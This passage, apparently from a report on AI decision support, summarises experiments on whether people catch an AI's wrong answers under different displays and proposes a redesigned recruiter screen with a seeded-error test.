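In the other two experiments, a separate group of 20 students saw each display. One experiment used the same kind of visual puzzle, and the other used questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten problems each student saw. In the table, "recovered" means that a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

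| Task and display | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, fluent explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law-school questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law-school questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law-school questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
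| Law-school questions, fluent explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

(The 57.0% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.)

On the visual puzzles, students recovered from more than twice as many errors with probabilities as with fluent explanations. This is weak evidence that designers should replace explanations with probabilities. Recovery did not differ significantly across the four displays that included the AI's answer (*p* = 0.055), and each group saw only 80 wrong answers in all. The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, to problems chosen separately for each system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers with explanations, and a network trained on such puzzles supplied those with probabilities.

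The ranking reversed on the law-school questions. Students with fluent explanations accepted more right answers, recovered from more wrong ones, and were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. Even so, they missed more than half of the AI's errors. Cohen and colleagues report that the accuracy advantage was highly significant, but they give identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

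Cohen and colleagues conclude that no form of support works best everywhere. They suggest that words suit verbal problems better than visual ones, and note that the model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on the law-school questions. The instructions to the AI may also have mattered. The team asked the model to explain its best choice on the visual puzzles, but to write a sentence or two about every option on the law-school questions, which gave students material to argue against the model's answer. Explaining every option resembles Miller's evidence for each option and the arguments for and against that Palod and colleagues tested. The experiments changed too many things at once to show whether the different instructions explain the results.

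The team also calculated how accurate decisions on the visual puzzles would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than ten points apart, and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than any group achieved. The calculation reused the answers of the 20 students who saw probabilities, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people. The result suggests that probabilities may be more useful for choosing which cases a person decides than for showing to that person.

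### A redesigned screen for the recruiter

The recruiter's current screen shows "reject", scores of 2 for experience, 4 for qualifications and 2 for leadership, and a paragraph justifying the recommendation. On a redesigned screen, the recruiter would first see only the application and click "invite" or "reject". Suppose the recruiter clicks "invite" for the applicant with the eighteen-month gap.

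The tool then displays its own recommendation, "reject", with three facts: it found no forklift certificate, it found no job between March 2024 and September 2025, and the applicant ran a warehouse for six years. Clicking on a fact opens the relevant line of the application or, if something is missing, the section where it should be. The recruiter opens the training section, finds the certificate under another name, and keeps the first answer, "invite". Accepting the recommendation takes as many clicks as overriding it. The tool stores the scores for auditors, and the employer records the first answer, the recommendation and the final decision.

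If a recruiter spent three minutes reading each of 200 applications and one minute checking its facts, the work would take over 13 hours. The recruiter could instead read and decide on only 60 applications before seeing the tool's proposals: the 40 for which the tool's confidence is lowest and 20 chosen at random. With a one-minute fact check for each of the other 140, the work would take 6 hours and 20 minutes. Asking recruiters to decide first only when the tool proposes a rejection would also save time, but they would soon learn that the request means "reject".

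| Design choice | Support |
|---|---|
| First answer before the recommendation | Evidence: forcing designs cut overreliance among lay people, with no gain in overall accuracy |
| First answers only on uncertain and random cases | Inference, partly from an untested calculation by Cohen and colleagues |
| Facts linked to lines of the application | Evidence from mazes and fact-checking; inference for hiring |
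| A fact on each side | Mixed evidence: a gain for Le and colleagues, none for Kornowicz |
| No scores on the screen | Evidence that agreeing verdicts on used cars raised deference; inference for scores |
| No paragraph of reasons | Evidence from MIT Solve, though fluent explanations helped on law-school questions |
| No percentage on the screen | Inference, because the evidence on probabilities is unsettled |
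| Equal clicks to accept and override | Inference |

Letting reviewers edit the scores would be an alternative to hiding them, but being able to edit sub-conclusions made little difference in the experiments on emails and sparrows.

### A test with seeded errors

No experiment has tested this combination of choices on recruiters. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users, which any team with a few dozen old cases can do.

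The team first collects 40 past applications with known answers. Several experienced recruiters judge each one independently without the tool, and the team keeps only the cases on which they agree. The tool should have been right about 30 of them and wrong about 10. Real errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Cohen and colleagues reached an error rate of four in ten by selecting problems that the AI had got wrong. If a tool has too few known errors, the team can delete the certificate from a copy of an application, run the tool on that copy, and show recruiters its output beside the original.

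The team then mixes these cases into ordinary work. Recruiters should know that test cases will appear but not which ones they are, and no real applicant's result should depend on them. Chance determines whether each recruiter sees a case on the old screen or the new one, with 15 right conclusions and 5 wrong ones on each. Nobody sees the same case twice. With 20 recruiters, each screen gets 300 decisions on right conclusions and 100 on wrong ones. The results might look like this:

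| Screen | Followed when right (*a*) | Followed when wrong (*b*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| New | 78% | 52% | 26 points |

In this invented example, the new screen helps recruiters tell right conclusions from wrong ones. If both rates had fallen by the same amount, the screen would only have made recruiters more suspicious. The 18-point drop in *b* has a margin of error of about 13 points, or somewhat more after adjusting for the fact that decisions by the same recruiter tend to be alike. Smaller effects need much larger tests. To reliably detect a fall in *b* from 60% to 50%, a team would need nearly 400 decisions on wrong conclusions for each screen, about five times as many as Cohen's groups made.

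The team must also adjust the results to the tool's real error rate. A quarter of the test conclusions are wrong, but the tool may be wrong less often in daily use. If it were wrong 10% of the time, recruiters with the new screen would catch 18 more of its 100 errors per 1,000 applications, but they would also overturn 18 more of its 900 correct conclusions. Their overall accuracy would stay the same, and the employer would have to decide which kind of mistake is worse. The actual numbers could still differ, since recruiters who see many errors in a test may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

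The team should also time the decisions and repeat the test after a few months. Quotations helped Google DeepMind's fact-checkers at first, but stopped helping once the fact-checkers had practised.
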